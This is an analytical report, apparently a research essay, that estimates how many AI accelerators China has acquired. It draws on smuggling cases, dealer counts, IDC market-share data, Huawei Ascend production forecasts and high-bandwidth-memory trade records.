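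The comparison may also confuse the share of cases caught with the share of volume caught. A tax authority that catches a quarter of evaders may have found much more than a quarter of the missing money, if it is better at catching big evaders. Selling $2.5 billion of servers to one company is probably harder to hide than selling a few dozen chips. Suppose investigators had found 80% of the volume in schemes as large as the alleged Supermicro and Megaspeed ones, but only 10% of the rest. Taking the allegations at face value, the total would be 252,000 ÷ 0.8 plus 30,000 ÷ 0.1, or about 615,000 H100-equivalents. A uniform detection rate of 25% gives almost twice that.

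Investigation delays have the opposite effect. David Rybicki, a lawyer quoted by Gerut, says that most export investigations take years to develop. By April 2026 investigators had had two years to find chips smuggled in early 2024, but only a few months to find those smuggled in late 2025. The detection rate for 2025 should therefore be lower for now, and will probably rise as more cases become public. A separate rate for each year's shipments would be better than a single rate for both.

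Epoch AI also writes that the true total is almost certainly above 300,000. This is hard to reconcile with its combined interval, which leaves about a 5% chance that the total is below 290,000. The interval is safer to rely on, because so much of the 300,000 depends on Megaspeed.

### Counting dealers instead

The resale estimate multiplies the number of dealers in China by the number of chips each one sells, so it doesn't need the detection rate. For 2024, Epoch AI uses 38 to 150 dealers and 204 to 12,000 chips per dealer per year. It then assumes that dealers handle about 82% of smuggled chips and that end users arrange the rest themselves.

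On a log scale, the midpoints of the two ranges are about 75 dealers and 1,560 chips per dealer. Multiplying them gives 117,000 chips, or about 143,000 after dividing by 0.82. Sales per dealer is by far the less certain input, because the top of its range is almost 60 times the bottom, compared with four times for the number of dealers.

Both ranges come from the CNAS model by Grunewald and Fist. The dealer range starts from a Wall Street Journal report of about 70 sellers, 25 of whom its reporters had contacted. Grunewald and Fist assumed the real number could be half or double that. Their own search found 132 listings for restricted chips on three Chinese websites, implying a stock of around 100,000 H100s. They call these data patchy and probably unreliable, and some of the listings may be fake.

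The estimate of sales volume came from news reports, which implied an average of about 200 chips per dealer per year but also included single orders of 2,000 to 4,800. Reporters are more likely to hear about large orders, which would make typical sales look too high, although the estimate could also be too low if the largest dealers avoid reporters.

Grunewald and Fist also considered a second route, in which cloud companies in South and Southeast Asia buy servers directly and send some to China. They gave it a 20% chance of having been a major route in 2024. Since then, two large Southeast Asian buyers have come to account for most of the computing power in Epoch AI's known cases. This suggests a model built around small dealers could miss a large part of the trade, unless the big buyers also sell through those dealers.

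### Combining and comparing the estimates

The resale model's median estimate for 2024 and 2025 together is 700,000 H100-equivalents, with a 90% interval of 230,000 to 2.3 million. Epoch AI combined this with the diversion estimate, which it weighted more heavily, and got 660,000, with an interval of 290,000 to 1.6 million.

Five of the twelve cases appear in both estimates, though they total only about 9,000 chips. A bigger overlap could come from the $1 billion of chips that the Financial Times traced through Chinese dealers in mid-2025, since Supermicro servers were prominent in that trade. Overlap makes the estimates' agreement less convincing, because both may be based on the same chips. It doesn't cause double counting, because Epoch AI averages the estimates instead of adding them.

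The averaging also makes the result look more precise than it is. Epoch AI averaged one random draw from each model, so a very low draw from one was usually offset by a higher draw from the other. That is reasonable if each model is partly right and their errors are independent. If only one is right, and nobody knows which, the analyst should draw sometimes from one and sometimes from the other, without averaging them. The median would then lie between 530,000 and 700,000, the lower limit between 180,000 and 230,000, and the upper limit between 1.6 million and 2.3 million.

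ChinaTalk projected the CNAS figure forward to 2025. Epoch AI compares its own results with both. For the two years together, the 452,000 H100-equivalents are ChinaTalk's own cumulative estimate, while the 378,000 chips are Epoch AI's sum of the CNAS and ChinaTalk counts (90% intervals in brackets):

| Period and source | Chips | H100-equivalents |
|---|---|---|
| 2024, CNAS | 136,000 (17,000–772,000) | 103,000 (13,000–599,000) |
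| 2024, Epoch AI | 169,000 (66,000–440,000) | 159,000 (64,000–419,000) |
| 2025, ChinaTalk | 216,000 (123,000–388,000) | 312,000 (176,000–565,000) |
| 2025, Epoch AI | 280,000 (110,000–751,000) | 480,000 (189,000–1.29 million) |
| Both years, CNAS and ChinaTalk | 378,000 (191,000–1.01 million) | 452,000 (194,000–1.3 million) |
| Both years, Epoch AI | 466,000 (211,000–1.09 million) | 663,000 (294,000–1.59 million) |

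Over both years, Epoch AI's median is 23% higher in chips but 47% higher in computing power, so much of the disagreement is about which chips smugglers moved. Epoch AI assumes 83% of the 2024 chips were H100s or H200s, against 67% for CNAS, with older A100s making up most of the rest. For 2025 it assumes about half were Blackwells, a larger share than ChinaTalk used. The Supermicro indictment supports a substantial Blackwell share, since it lists B200s among the restricted chips.

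The three similar estimates are not independent. ChinaTalk started from the CNAS estimate, and half of Epoch AI's model uses the CNAS figures for dealers and sales. If the average dealer sold half as many chips as CNAS assumed, all three estimates would fall. Only the diversion side of Epoch AI's model is a largely separate check, and it depends on the borrowed detection rate.

A count of China's stock can reasonably use 660,000 H100-equivalents as its central estimate of undeclared imports through 2025, but a range of about 200,000 to 2 million is safer than the published range.

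New cases shouldn't simply be added to the estimate of 660,000 chips. At about $34,000 per chip, the $300 million of servers in the California case would contain around 8,800 chips. If they reached China before 2026, the estimate already includes them in its allowance for undetected chips. The case would then raise the number of known chips and the share that investigators have detected, but it would not by itself raise the total.

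## Measuring what is lost when chips are made in China

An accelerator that Huawei makes and sells inside China never passes a customs officer, so correcting for re-exports, false labels or smuggling won't find it. How badly this damages a count depends on the border share, the fraction of a state's newly acquired accelerators that entered as declared imports:

*border share = declared imports ÷ (declared imports + undeclared imports + domestic production − exports)*

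A state that declares 90 imported chips and makes 10 more for its own use has a border share of 90%. Nobody publishes this share for China. The nearest substitute is market research on which brands of chip Chinese buyers receive.

### Shipments in the first half of 2026

The most recent figures come from a report by IDC, a market research company, that Reuters saw in October. Nvidia shipped 678,000 AI accelerators in China from January to June 2026, 44% fewer than a year earlier. Huawei shipped 572,000, up from just over 300,000. TechNode's *Nvidia's China AI-chip share falls to 34% as Huawei reaches 28%* (2026) also gives market shares of 7% for Alibaba's chip unit T-Head, 5% for Cambricon, 4% for Baidu's Kunlunxin and 3% for Hygon.

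TechNode doesn't give the total, but the rounded shares narrow it to a small range. If Nvidia's 678,000 chips were between 33.5% and 34.5% of the market, the total was between 1.965 and 2.024 million. Huawei's figures give a range of 2.007 to 2.080 million, so only a total between 2.007 and 2.024 million fits both. AdValorem's *1‑Quarter Shift* (2026), an investment firm's summary of the same report, puts it at 2.008 million.

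The six named companies account for 81% of shipments, which leaves about 380,000 chips. Some of these probably came from the American company AMD, which had 4% of the market in 2025 according to The Decoder's *Chinese chipmakers now control 41 percent of China's AI accelerator market*, so the foreign brands' share was probably a little above 34%. The rest came from smaller Chinese firms, which is consistent with the headline of Li (2026), *China's AI chip share tops 50%, but Nvidia still rules frontier training*.

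If we treat Nvidia's chips as declared imports and all others as domestic, China's border share was 34%. Both assumptions are partly wrong, but the estimate is good enough to show how the accuracy of a count has changed.

### How errors in domestic output grow

Suppose the analyst knows imports exactly but has to guess domestic output. Then

*error in the total = (1 − border share) × error in domestic output*

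A 50% error in estimated domestic output changes the total chip count by only 5% when 90% of the chips are imported, but by 33% when 34% are imported.

Foreign companies' share of China's AI chip market has fallen sharply in a few years. *Nvidia loses its AI chip edge in China* (2026) reports that Nvidia's Jensen Huang told the Associated Press the company had about 95% of the Chinese market before the export controls. For 2024, Maginative's *China just Banned its Tech Giants from Buying NVIDIA Chips* compares about 1 million Nvidia H20s with an estimated 450,000 Huawei Ascend 910Bs. In 2025, Nvidia had 55% of the market and AMD had 4%, according to IDC. The investment firm Bernstein expects Nvidia's share to fall to 8% in 2026, according to MarketScale's *Nvidia's China AI chip share is forecast to collapse*.

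| Period | Foreign brands' share | Error in the total if domestic output is 50% off |
|---|---|---|
| Before the export controls (Huang) | 95% | 2.5% |
| 2024 (H20 and Ascend 910B only) | 69% | 15.5% |
| 2025 (IDC) | 59% | 20.5% |
| January to June 2026 (IDC, Nvidia only) | 34% | 33% |
| 2026 (Bernstein's forecast) | 8% | 46% |

These errors apply to the chips acquired in each period. The error in the total stock grows more slowly, because the stock still includes chips from years when imports dominated. IDC's figures for 2025 and the first half of 2026 add up to about 6 million accelerators, just over half of them foreign, so a 50% error in domestic output would change that total by about 25%.

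Correcting customs data improves the total count less than it used to. Removing a 10% error from the import figures improves the total by 9% when imports make up 90% of the chips, but by only 3.4% when they make up 34%. An analyst with a limited budget should now spend most of it on studying Chinese factories.

### From TSMC's dies to SMIC's

A chip's brand is only a rough guide to whether it appears in customs data. Some Nvidia chips enter China undeclared or falsely declared, so they count towards Nvidia's market share but not towards the border share. Some Chinese-branded chips, meanwhile, have been imported. Samsung announced in 2019 that it would manufacture and package Baidu's first Kunlun chip. If it did both, the finished accelerator reached China as an import.

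Huawei's Ascend chips fall between imported chips and chips made entirely in China. Epoch AI cites a teardown that found logic dies from TSMC and memory from Samsung and SK Hynix in the Ascend 910C, Huawei's leading chip in 2025. American rules stopped Huawei from ordering from TSMC in 2020, so it got dies through front companies. In 2024 TSMC halted shipments to Sophgo, a Chinese chip designer, after a die that matched Sophgo's order turned up in a Huawei processor. Sophgo denies doing any business with Huawei.

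Those dies crossed a border, so a customs record would have shown integrated circuits from Taiwan, with the front company as the buyer. The finished Ascends count as domestic production because workers packaged them in China, but an analyst who had identified the dies could still have estimated how many Ascends they would make. Each 910C needs two dies, so a million dies would make at most 500,000 chips, and fewer after packaging failures.

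They would have been hard to identify from published totals because they probably shared a customs code with ordinary processors. Taiwanese export declarations name the buyer and would have been much more useful, but only to someone who already suspected that buyer.

Even this weak evidence is disappearing. Epoch AI expects Huawei's new chip, the Ascend 950, to depend much more on SMIC, China's leading contract chipmaker. The chip's design seems to reflect this change, with two logic dies of about 400 square millimetres each, compared with two of about 665 in the 910C. Smaller dies are less likely to contain a defect, which matters more on SMIC's less mature process, so they should give Huawei more working chips per wafer.

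Huawei also stockpiled and smuggled foreign logic wafers during 2024 and 2025. Epoch AI thinks Huawei used up much of that stock in 2025 and assumes the rest will be gone by the end of 2026. It forecasts that Huawei will produce 1.07 million 950s and 430,000 910Cs in 2026, so about 71% of the output would be the newer 950. The logic in an Ascend leaves no trade record when SMIC makes the dies and a Chinese factory packages them, although the chip's memory may still come from abroad.

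### Beijing's restrictions on Nvidia

The border share has also fallen because China has been turning away foreign chips. According to Briefly's *Beijing demands Chinese tech terminate Nvidia orders*, Chinese authorities sent letters to leading technology firms in the summer of 2025 discouraging them from using the H20, especially for sensitive government work. The H20 matters less now that Washington licenses the much faster H200.

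In September 2025 China's internet regulator, the Cyberspace Administration of China, told companies including ByteDance and Alibaba to stop testing the RTX Pro 6000D, a workstation card that Nvidia had slowed down to meet American rules, and to cancel their orders. Accounts differ on how much trade this instruction prevented. Bloomberg Government's *China Tells Tech Cos to Stop Buying Nvidia AI Chips* (2025) relays a Financial Times report that several companies had planned to buy tens of thousands of the cards. But Stan (2026) writes in *Nvidia blames "outdated" curbs as China orders $35bn of RTX PRO 5500s* that Chinese firms had shown little interest because they hoped for something better. Even tens of thousands would have been few compared with the 2.2 million Nvidia cards that IDC counted that year.

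Beijing has since used customs directly, adding the RTX 5090D V2 (a version of Nvidia's top gaming card made for China) to a customs ban list on 15 May 2026, according to the Financial Times report summarised in Trivium China's *Beijing reportedly bans imports of some gaming chips* (2026). Shops could declare the card when they imported it in April, but anyone importing it in June would have had to hide it, so imports of the same product went from declared to undeclared within weeks.

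The H200 is the most important case. President Trump approved its sale to selected Chinese customers in December 2025, but each purchase also needs approval from the National Development and Reform Commission, China's economic planning agency. In mid-July 2026, US Commerce official Jeffrey Kessler told Congress that only a "very small quantity" had reached the mainland and Hong Kong (Quaggin, 2026, *US says Nvidia's H200 exports to China remain 'trivial' despite approvals*). ByteDance and Tencent then received roughly 10,000 each, according to Tom's Hardware's *First Nvidia H200 shipments reach China*. Beijing wanted buyers to keep most of their licensed chips off the mainland, and regulators pointed them to Hong Kong.

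AsiaOne's *Nvidia chips pile up in Hong Kong as China withholds import approval* (2026) cites two people familiar with the matter, who said about 600,000 H200s were in Hong Kong by early November. Beijing had still not approved imports at scale in mid-November, according to EconoTimes' *Hong Kong H200 Inventory Awaits Shipment* (2026), which also reports that a university bought two H200s in October for 437,350 yuan (roughly $60,000) each. That is at least twice what Epoch AI estimates the chip sold for in 2025, and about what one would expect if few H200s were reaching mainland China.

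Trade data could show whether the report of 600,000 chips is accurate. If Kessler was right, nearly all of those chips must have reached Hong Kong after mid-July. At $22,000 to $30,000 each, they would be worth $13 billion to $18 billion, which should be visible in Hong Kong's import statistics even without company names.

Whether the stockpile counts as China's depends on whether "China" includes Hong Kong. Hong Kong keeps its own customs records, so these chips do not appear in the mainland's import data, even though they are on Chinese territory and a short drive from Shenzhen. Since an H200 counts as one H100-equivalent, the stockpile would amount to about two thirds of the computing power that Epoch AI expects from Huawei's 2026 output. An analyst should count Hong Kong separately and give the total with and without it.

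Export licences would be a poor basis for counting China's AI chips. American officials approved the export of more than 879,000 Nvidia and AMD chips to China between December 2025 and May 2026, but their records mark the entries "Approved, not shipped" (EconoTimes' *U.S. Records Show Approvals for More Than 879,000 AI Chips for China* (2026)).

### Is Nvidia's share 34% or zero?

Tom's Hardware reports that Huang told investors Nvidia's share of the Chinese market had fallen from 95% to zero. That is hard to reconcile with the figure of 678,000 Nvidia accelerators shipped in six months.

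H200s can't explain Nvidia's 34% market share, because so few had arrived by July. The Chinese news site 凤凰网's *英伟达中国数据中心AI芯片市场份额降至34% 出货量同比降44%* (2026) reports that IDC did not say which products make up the 34%, or whether they include the banned B200 and B300. AdValorem says these chips are absent from the data but gives no detail, so 凤凰网's account seems safer.

IDC counted 2.2 million Nvidia cards in 2025. Nvidia's H20 sales that year were about $6 billion, or roughly 530,000 chips. Adding Epoch AI's central estimate of 280,000 smuggled chips gives 810,000, which leaves about 1.4 million cards unaccounted for. Some may be H20s that Nvidia sold in 2024 and server makers delivered later. But this delay can't easily explain the figure for the first half of 2026, which began eight months after the main H20 trade stopped.

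The most likely explanation is that IDC counts cards that Huang leaves out. Tom's Hardware, citing the Financial Times, reports that Chinese technology companies have bought more than 1 million Nvidia gaming and workstation GPUs for AI work in a single year (*Chinese AI companies buy 1 million Nvidia GPUs in a single year*), which is about the right size to explain the difference. If 500,000 of IDC's 678,000 were such cards, removing them would leave 178,000 Nvidia accelerators in a market of 1.5 million, or 12%. That is not far from Bernstein's 8%, and the remaining 178,000 could be mostly smuggled chips. Huang's zero would then be roughly true of the data-centre chips that Nvidia can legally sell. He also has a reason to put it starkly, since he often argues that the American restrictions have handed the market to Huawei.

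This is still a guess, because IDC describes its figures as data-centre chips and may not count gaming cards. But it means China's border share could be anywhere from a few percent to a little over a third, depending largely on whether gaming cards are counted as accelerators.

I would be inclined to exclude gaming cards from a count for 2023, but a count for 2027 should include both gaming and workstation cards, on a separate line. Liu reports in *Nvidia's Desktop Chips Become China's Fallback for AI Training* that ByteDance and others have recently found they can train models on desktop chips by connecting large numbers of them. ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent have also ordered more than 3 million RTX PRO 5500 workstation cards, with deliveries due from early 2027, according to Stan. Total Chinese orders exceed 6 million, and Nvidia may fill only 5% to 10% of them, which could still mean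 300,000 to 600,000 cards.

### The border share in computing power

An analyst should also calculate the share in H100-equivalents, but this is possible only for Huawei and Nvidia, and only roughly.

Epoch AI converts Huawei's 1.5 million Ascend chips for 2026 into 880,000 H100-equivalents. An Ascend 950 performs about 1,000 trillion 8-bit operations per second, or 0.51 of an H100, so the 1.07 million 950s provide about 540,000 H100-equivalents. The other 340,000 must come from the 430,000 910Cs, at about 0.79 each, which makes the older 910C faster than the 950 by this measure.

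The 950 comes in two versions, the 950PR and the 950DT. Huawei does not plan to ship the 950DT until the last quarter, so its first-half shipments were probably 950PRs and 910Cs. If it shipped those two chips in the proportions that Epoch AI expects for the year, the 572,000 Ascends averaged 0.61 H100-equivalents each, or about 350,000 in total.

The mix of Nvidia chips is unknown, and their computing power varies widely. An H20 counts as 0.15 H100 equivalents, while a smuggled B200 counts as 2.5. The United States generally requires an export licence for chips with a total processing performance of 4,800 or more, so a card that Nvidia can sell without one counts as at most 0.30.

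| Assumption about Nvidia's 678,000 chips | Nvidia's H100-equivalents | Nvidia's share of the two firms' total | Share that importers could have declared |
|---|---|---|---|
| All H20s | 101,000 | 23% | 23% |
| All cards just below the licence limit | 206,000 | 37% | 37% |
| 90% cards just below the limit, 10% smuggled B200s | 355,000 | 50% | 26% |

Nvidia had 54% of the two firms' shipments by number of chips, but a smaller share by computing power in all three cases. The last row shows that brand share can mislead, because replacing a tenth of the legal cards with smuggled B200s raises Nvidia's share from 37% to 50% but lowers the share that customs could have recorded from 37% to 26%.

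Counting chips from other Chinese firms would lower all these percentages. The Chinese companies that IDC names besides Huawei shipped about 19% of all chips, or roughly 380,000, but these chips include several models with very different speeds, and IDC's published figures don't break them down by model.

### Estimating Ascend production without customs data

An error of 50% in domestic output may sound pessimistic, but official and private estimates of Huawei's production have differed by much more:

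| Source | Period | Ascends | What the figure measures |
|---|---|---|---|
| US Commerce Department, June 2025 | 2025 | At most 200,000 | Expected production |
| Epoch AI | 2025 | 800,000 | Estimated production |
| IDC | 2025 | 812,000 | Shipments in China |
| IDC | January to June 2026 | 572,000 | Shipments in China |
| Epoch AI | 2026 | 1.5 million | Forecast production |

Kessler gave the Commerce Department's figure to Congress halfway through the year. If Epoch AI and IDC are right, it was about 75% too low. Replacing IDC's 2025 figure of 812,000 Ascends with 200,000 would cut its total for China from 4 million accelerators to about 3.4 million, a 15% drop from changing one company's figure.

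One possible reason for the gap is that the department counted only chips with SMIC dies and left out those Huawei could make from its stock of TSMC dies. The department did not publish its method. Kessler was also defending the export controls, and a low figure helped his case. The later estimates deserve more weight because Epoch AI and IDC could look at the whole year and reached nearly the same number.

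IDC's figure of 572,000 Ascends for the first half of 2026 is also consistent with Epoch AI's forecast of 1.5 million for the year, provided that the 950DT arrives on time and in the expected numbers. To meet the forecast, Huawei would have to ship about 930,000 Ascends in the second half, 62% more than in the first. The forecast includes 320,000 of the 950DT, nearly all of which would arrive after June. Without them, it is 1.18 million, and IDC's first-half figure is 48% of that.

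Epoch AI builds its 2026 estimate from the memory available for each model, but half of the total comes from a press report that Huawei planned to ship 750,000 of its 950PR chips. Epoch AI notes that its total matches a Wall Street Journal report of Huawei's plans. This is somewhat reassuring, but a plan that reached the press through Huawei or its suppliers may be too optimistic, in which case both figures would be too high.

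Another substitute for trade data is to divide a company's chip revenue by the price per chip. This works best for a company like Cambricon, which sells little besides AI chips and publishes accounts because its shares trade in Shanghai. It works badly for Huawei, whose accounts don't separate Ascend chips from its other products. Prices are also uncertain. Epoch AI found no authoritative price for the 950DT and assumed $20,000. If the true price were $15,000, the same revenue would mean a third more chips.

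Revenue figures also exclude chips that a company makes for its own use. When T-Head supplies Alibaba's data centres, the sale is internal to the group and does not count towards Alibaba's consolidated revenue. This omission is significant because The Decoder puts T-Head at 265,000 cards in 2025, second among Chinese firms.

Market research is the only method that covers all the brands at once, but outsiders can't see how the researchers define an accelerator or where their numbers come from. Bernstein put Nvidia's 2025 share at about 40%, while IDC put it at 55%. Part of that gap may come from different definitions, but neither firm has published enough to check.

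For now, an analyst could use 800,000 Ascends for 2025 and treat anything from 600,000 to 1 million as plausible. For 2026, it is better to use IDC's shipment figures for the months they cover and Epoch AI's forecast for the remaining months, then replace the forecast when IDC publishes again. Adding IDC's half-year figure to Epoch AI's full-year figure would count that half-year's 572,000 chips twice.

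### Ascends sold abroad

Customs can count a Chinese-made chip if Huawei exports it. A Malaysian buyer of Huawei's Ascend servers would have to declare them as imports, and China should record the export. If the sale is legal in both countries, shipment-level records might include the product's name, as they did for Shreya's servers.

The conversion would need different prices from those for Nvidia hardware. Units would also have to be counted carefully, because Huawei's CloudMatrix 384 spreads 384 Ascend chips over 16 racks, and customs could record it as one machine or as 16. If it were recorded as 16, an analyst who assumed Nvidia's 72 chips per rack would count 1,152 chips instead of 384.

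Exports would reveal little about total production by themselves, because most Ascends seem to stay in China. But a few exported chips could help in another way. Investigators could open them to see who made the dies, and when. If Huawei numbers its chips in order, they could also estimate the total from serial numbers, as Allied statisticians did for German tanks in the Second World War:

*total ≈ m × (1 + 1/k) − 1*

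Here *m* is the highest serial number seen and *k* is the number of chips examined. If the highest number among 20 chips were 760,000, the estimate would be about 798,000. The method assumes that serial numbers start at one and have no gaps, and that the exported chips are a random sample of the whole production run. A single batch sold to one foreign customer would not be a random sample. Huawei could also defeat the method by assigning serial numbers at random.

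## Counting high-bandwidth memory instead

The memory inside a Chinese-made Ascend chip may still have been imported. Three companies dominate the supply of HBM. In the second quarter of 2026, SK Hynix had 50% of worldwide HBM revenue, Samsung 33% and Micron 18%, according to market research in Reuters' *China’s CXMT to start advanced AI memory production despite poor yields* (2026). SK Hynix and Samsung are South Korean, so South Korea's export records should cover most of the world's supply.

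Each accelerator model also needs a fixed number of HBM stacks, so dividing China's supply of stacks by that number gives the most chips it could have made. This equals the number actually made only if HBM is scarcer than every other part. Patel, Kourabi and colleagues (2025) argued in *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp* that Huawei was reaching that point in late 2025. They expected SMIC to make enough dies that year for 1 million Ascend 910Cs and almost half a million older 910Bs, but only about 805,000 Ascends to ship because there would be too little memory for the rest.

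The table uses Epoch AI's figures for Huawei's chips. Its last column allows for a packaging yield of 80%, meaning one package in five fails during assembly and its memory is lost.

| Chip | Memory | HBM stacks in the chip | Stacks used per working chip |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ascend 910B | 64 GB | 4 of 16 GB | 5 |
| Ascend 910C | 128 GB | 8 of 16 GB | 10 |
| Ascend 950DT, smaller version | 96 GB | 4 of 24 GB | 5 |
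| Ascend 950DT, larger version | 144 GB | 4 of 36 GB | 5 |
| Ascend 950PR | 128 GB | Probably none | None |

The type of stack matters as well as the number. Most of the foreign HBM that China stockpiled is an older generation, HBM2E, in 16 GB stacks. These fit the 910C but are too small and too slow for Huawei's newest chip, the 950DT.

### Finding HBM in the trade statistics

HBM falls under code 8542.32, which covers all memory chips, including the ordinary DRAM that computers and phones use as working memory. The Japan Tariff Association's *HS Code 8542.32* lists flash memory under the same six digits.

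South Korea divides the code further. It has one line for DRAM and another, 8542.32.3000, for "multichip integrated circuits", which customs records in both units and kilograms, according to Treayo's *What is the Korea import tariff for HS 85423230 (Multichip integrated circuits)?*. An HBM stack contains several dies, so it seems to belong on the multichip line, and Korean analysts use exports of "multi-chip packages" to follow the HBM trade. But the category also includes memory for mobile devices, as KED Global's *SK Hynix’s HBM exports plummet, now susceptible to seasonal demand* (2025) explains.

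Korea sent $994 million of these packages to Taiwan in January 2025. If HBM made up 80% of the value and cost $15 per GB, the shipments contained about 53 million GB, or 2.2 million stacks of 24 GB. If HBM made up only half the value, they contained 1.4 million stacks. Counting accelerators from the customs codes for computers also requires assuming their share of the trade, though the category here is much narrower.

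The Korean figures are especially useful because analysts can break them down by the towns where the memory makers have their plants, which gives something close to company totals. KED Global reported $1.29 billion of exports in January 2025 from SK Hynix's plants in Icheon and Cheongju. Taiwan's subdivisions of the code matter less, because Korea's exports to Taiwan already include the Korean stacks sent there for packaging. Analysts would need a separate source for Micron's stacks.

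Memory prices have risen so fast that value is currently a poor guide to quantity. Worldwide memory exports reached a record value in April 2026 while the volume stayed roughly flat, according to SemiAnalysis' *ChipBook May '26 Edition* (2026). South Korea's chip exports that month weighed 11.9% less than a year earlier, although their value rose sharply (TrendForce, *South Korea Chip Export Volume Falls Yet Revenue Surges*, 2026). An analyst who divided the 2026 value by a 2025 price would infer a large increase in stacks that did not occur, so the unit and weight columns deserve more attention here than for servers.

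The destination in export records may also not be the final one. Hong Kong took 18.4% of Korea's chip exports in 2024, on top of the mainland's 33.3%, and much of that probably went on to the mainland (Asia News Network's *South Korea’s chip exports to China slow amid surge in Taiwan shipments*). Most HBM for Nvidia's chips has gone to Taiwan, but Korean data now show a sharp shift towards Malaysia, according to DIGITIMES. That could mean more packaging work in Malaysia or more re-exports from it, and Malaysian records would be needed to tell which.

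### Memory that arrives with a processor attached

On 2 December 2024 the United States restricted exports to China of memory with a bandwidth density above 2 GB/s per square millimetre (The Asia Business Daily's *Minimizing Impact on Korean Companies from US HBM Export Controls*). The restriction applies to HBM shipped by itself. A chip that already contains HBM can still go to China if its processor stays within the separate performance limits, according to an analysis quoted in SemiWiki's *Hei, where did you learn that trick Faraday?*

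This exception also keeps the memory out of counts based on the memory code, because stacks that arrive in a package with a logic die fall under 8542.31, or under 8473.30 if the package is on a board.

Chinese companies may be using this route to get memory for their own chips. *China's CXMT Is Set to Challenge DRAM Incumbents* (Wang, Xie and Patel, 2026) describes intermediaries in third countries that appear to ship partly assembled modules to China, where companies remove the HBM and repackage it with Chinese processors. The evidence comes from conversations with people in the industry, so the volume is unknown. Such memory would leave Korea under 8542.32 and enter China from a different country under a different code, so a mirror comparison of the memory code would not detect it.

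Shipment-level records might reveal it, because a package with four 16 GB stacks contains $960 of memory at $15 per GB, which would be an unusually high price for a chip described as a simple controller.

Ordinary accelerator imports also bring a lot of HBM into China. Nvidia's H20 carries 96 GB, so the 1.5 million H20s that China bought contained about 144 million GB. An analyst estimating domestic production has to exclude this memory, or they will count the H20s as imports and then count their memory again as Ascend chips that Huawei never made.

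### Working out what is left of the stockpile

Patel and colleagues estimate that China bought 13 million stacks of HBM before the controls took full effect on 31 December 2024. Samsung supplied 11.4 million of these directly, including 7 million in the last month, and they say its Chinese customers passed the memory on to Huawei. Samsung and SK Hynix say they stopped doing business with Huawei after the United States restricted it (SemiWiki), so even complete shipping records would probably list other buyers.

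Epoch AI uses the 13 million stacks to estimate how many more 910Cs Huawei could make from 2026 onwards. It assumes that each stack holds 16 GB, that 80% of them went to Huawei and that the packaging yield was 80%. In stacks, the calculation is:

1. Huawei received 13 million × 0.8 = 10.4 million.
2. It used 300,000 × 5 = 1.5 million for the 910Bs it made in late 2024 and 2025.
3. It used 610,000 × 10 = 6.1 million for 910Cs over the same period.
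4. That leaves 10.4 − 1.5 − 6.1 = 2.8 million.
5. At 10 stacks per working chip, 2.8 million stacks are enough for 280,000 more 910Cs.

The same calculation fits in one line:

*910Cs still possible = (13 million × Huawei's share × yield ÷ 8) − 760,000*

The 760,000 is what Huawei had already made, with each 910B counting as half a 910C because it has half the memory. Neither the share nor the yield is known precisely, and the answer changes a lot with both:

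| Huawei's share | 70% yield | 80% yield | 90% yield |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70% | 40,000 | 150,000 | 260,000 |
| 80% | 150,000 | 280,000 | 410,000 |
| 90% | 260,000 | 410,000 | 560,000 |

The remainder is unstable because it is a small difference between two large numbers. Lowering Huawei's share from 80% to 70% cuts its memory by an eighth, but cuts the number of chips it could still make by nearly half.

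For a count of China's stock, the cumulative total is more useful than the remainder. Under Epoch AI's assumptions, Huawei's part of the stockpile was enough for 1.04 million 910Cs in total, or 910,000 if its share was 70%. This total also doesn't depend on estimates of past production. If Huawei made 100,000 more 910Cs in 2025 than Epoch AI thinks, it has memory for 100,000 fewer now, and the total is the same. Patel and colleagues give a higher figure, 1.6 million 910Cs, but they divide all 13 million stacks by eight, without allowing for packaging failures or other Chinese chip companies.

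### Is 13 million right?

Epoch AI's main text gives the stockpile only as "more than 10 million" stacks. If it was exactly 10 million, Huawei would have had memory left for just 40,000 more 910Cs.

Epoch AI dates the purchase of all 13 million to the last few months of 2024, but a rough check on Samsung's output makes this doubtful. Chiang and Strom (2025), in *SK Hynix, Samsung see exports of multi-chip packages fall in January 2025*, relay an estimate that Samsung supplied just over "2 billion GB" of HBM worldwide in the fourth quarter. The unit is almost certainly gigabits, because two billion gigabytes at $15 per gigabyte would have been worth $30 billion, while Samsung's revenue from all DRAM in 2025 was about $72 billion, according to Wang and colleagues.

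Samsung's supply for the quarter, two billion gigabits, is 250 million GB, or 15.6 million stacks of 16 GB. Seven million stacks in one month would be 45% of that supply, and 11.4 million would be 73%. China normally took about 20% of Samsung's HBM exports (The Asia Business Daily's *US Imposes Export Controls on HBM from China*). A rush to beat the controls could explain a rise to 45%, especially if Samsung had unsold stock. A rise to 73% is harder to believe, so some of the 11.4 million stacks had probably reached China earlier in the year.

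In the extreme case, the 13 million stacks had to last from January 2024, and the calculation should also subtract the Ascends that Huawei made earlier in 2024. Patel and colleagues count 507,000 Ascends shipped that year, mostly 910Bs, and their figures imply another 152,000 910Bs in 2025. Treating all of these as 910Bs gives 659,000, or 359,000 more than Epoch AI subtracts. Those extra chips would have used another 1.8 million stacks, leaving enough for only about 100,000 more 910Cs.

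Korean export data support the idea of a rush. Multi-chip package exports from Samsung's plants fell 62.3% between December 2024 and January 2025, about twice the fall at SK Hynix, which sold most of its HBM to the United States. But Samsung's exports include mobile memory, and Chiang and Strom note that some of its HBM customers were waiting for improved products.

Broader statistics are less helpful. South Korea's chip exports to China were nearly $4 billion in February 2025, 31.8% (about $1.9 billion) less than a year earlier. Mobile World Live's *Korea chip sales to China plunge* (2025) attributed the fall to the HBM controls. But if Samsung supplied 250 million GB of HBM a quarter at $15 per GB and China took a fifth, its HBM sales to China were only about $250 million a month, so most of the fall must have had other causes.

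### Inferring smuggled memory from company accounts

No trade statistic shows how much HBM has entered China illegally since the controls, so Epoch AI estimated the amount from the monthly revenue reports of CoAsia and Faraday. It describes both companies as Samsung distributors, and both are allegedly involved in smuggling HBM to China. Some analysts suspect that sharp increases in their revenue came from restricted memory. Epoch AI treats all revenue above a normal level as sales of smuggled HBM, converts it to gigabytes at $15 per GB, and assumes that 80% of the memory went to Huawei.

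By this method, smuggled HBM let Huawei save enough of its stockpile in 2025 to make another 150,000 910Cs in 2026. Adding these to the 280,000 gives the 430,000 910Cs that Epoch AI forecasts for the year. The memory smuggled in 2026 would be enough for another 80,000 chips, all 950DTs.

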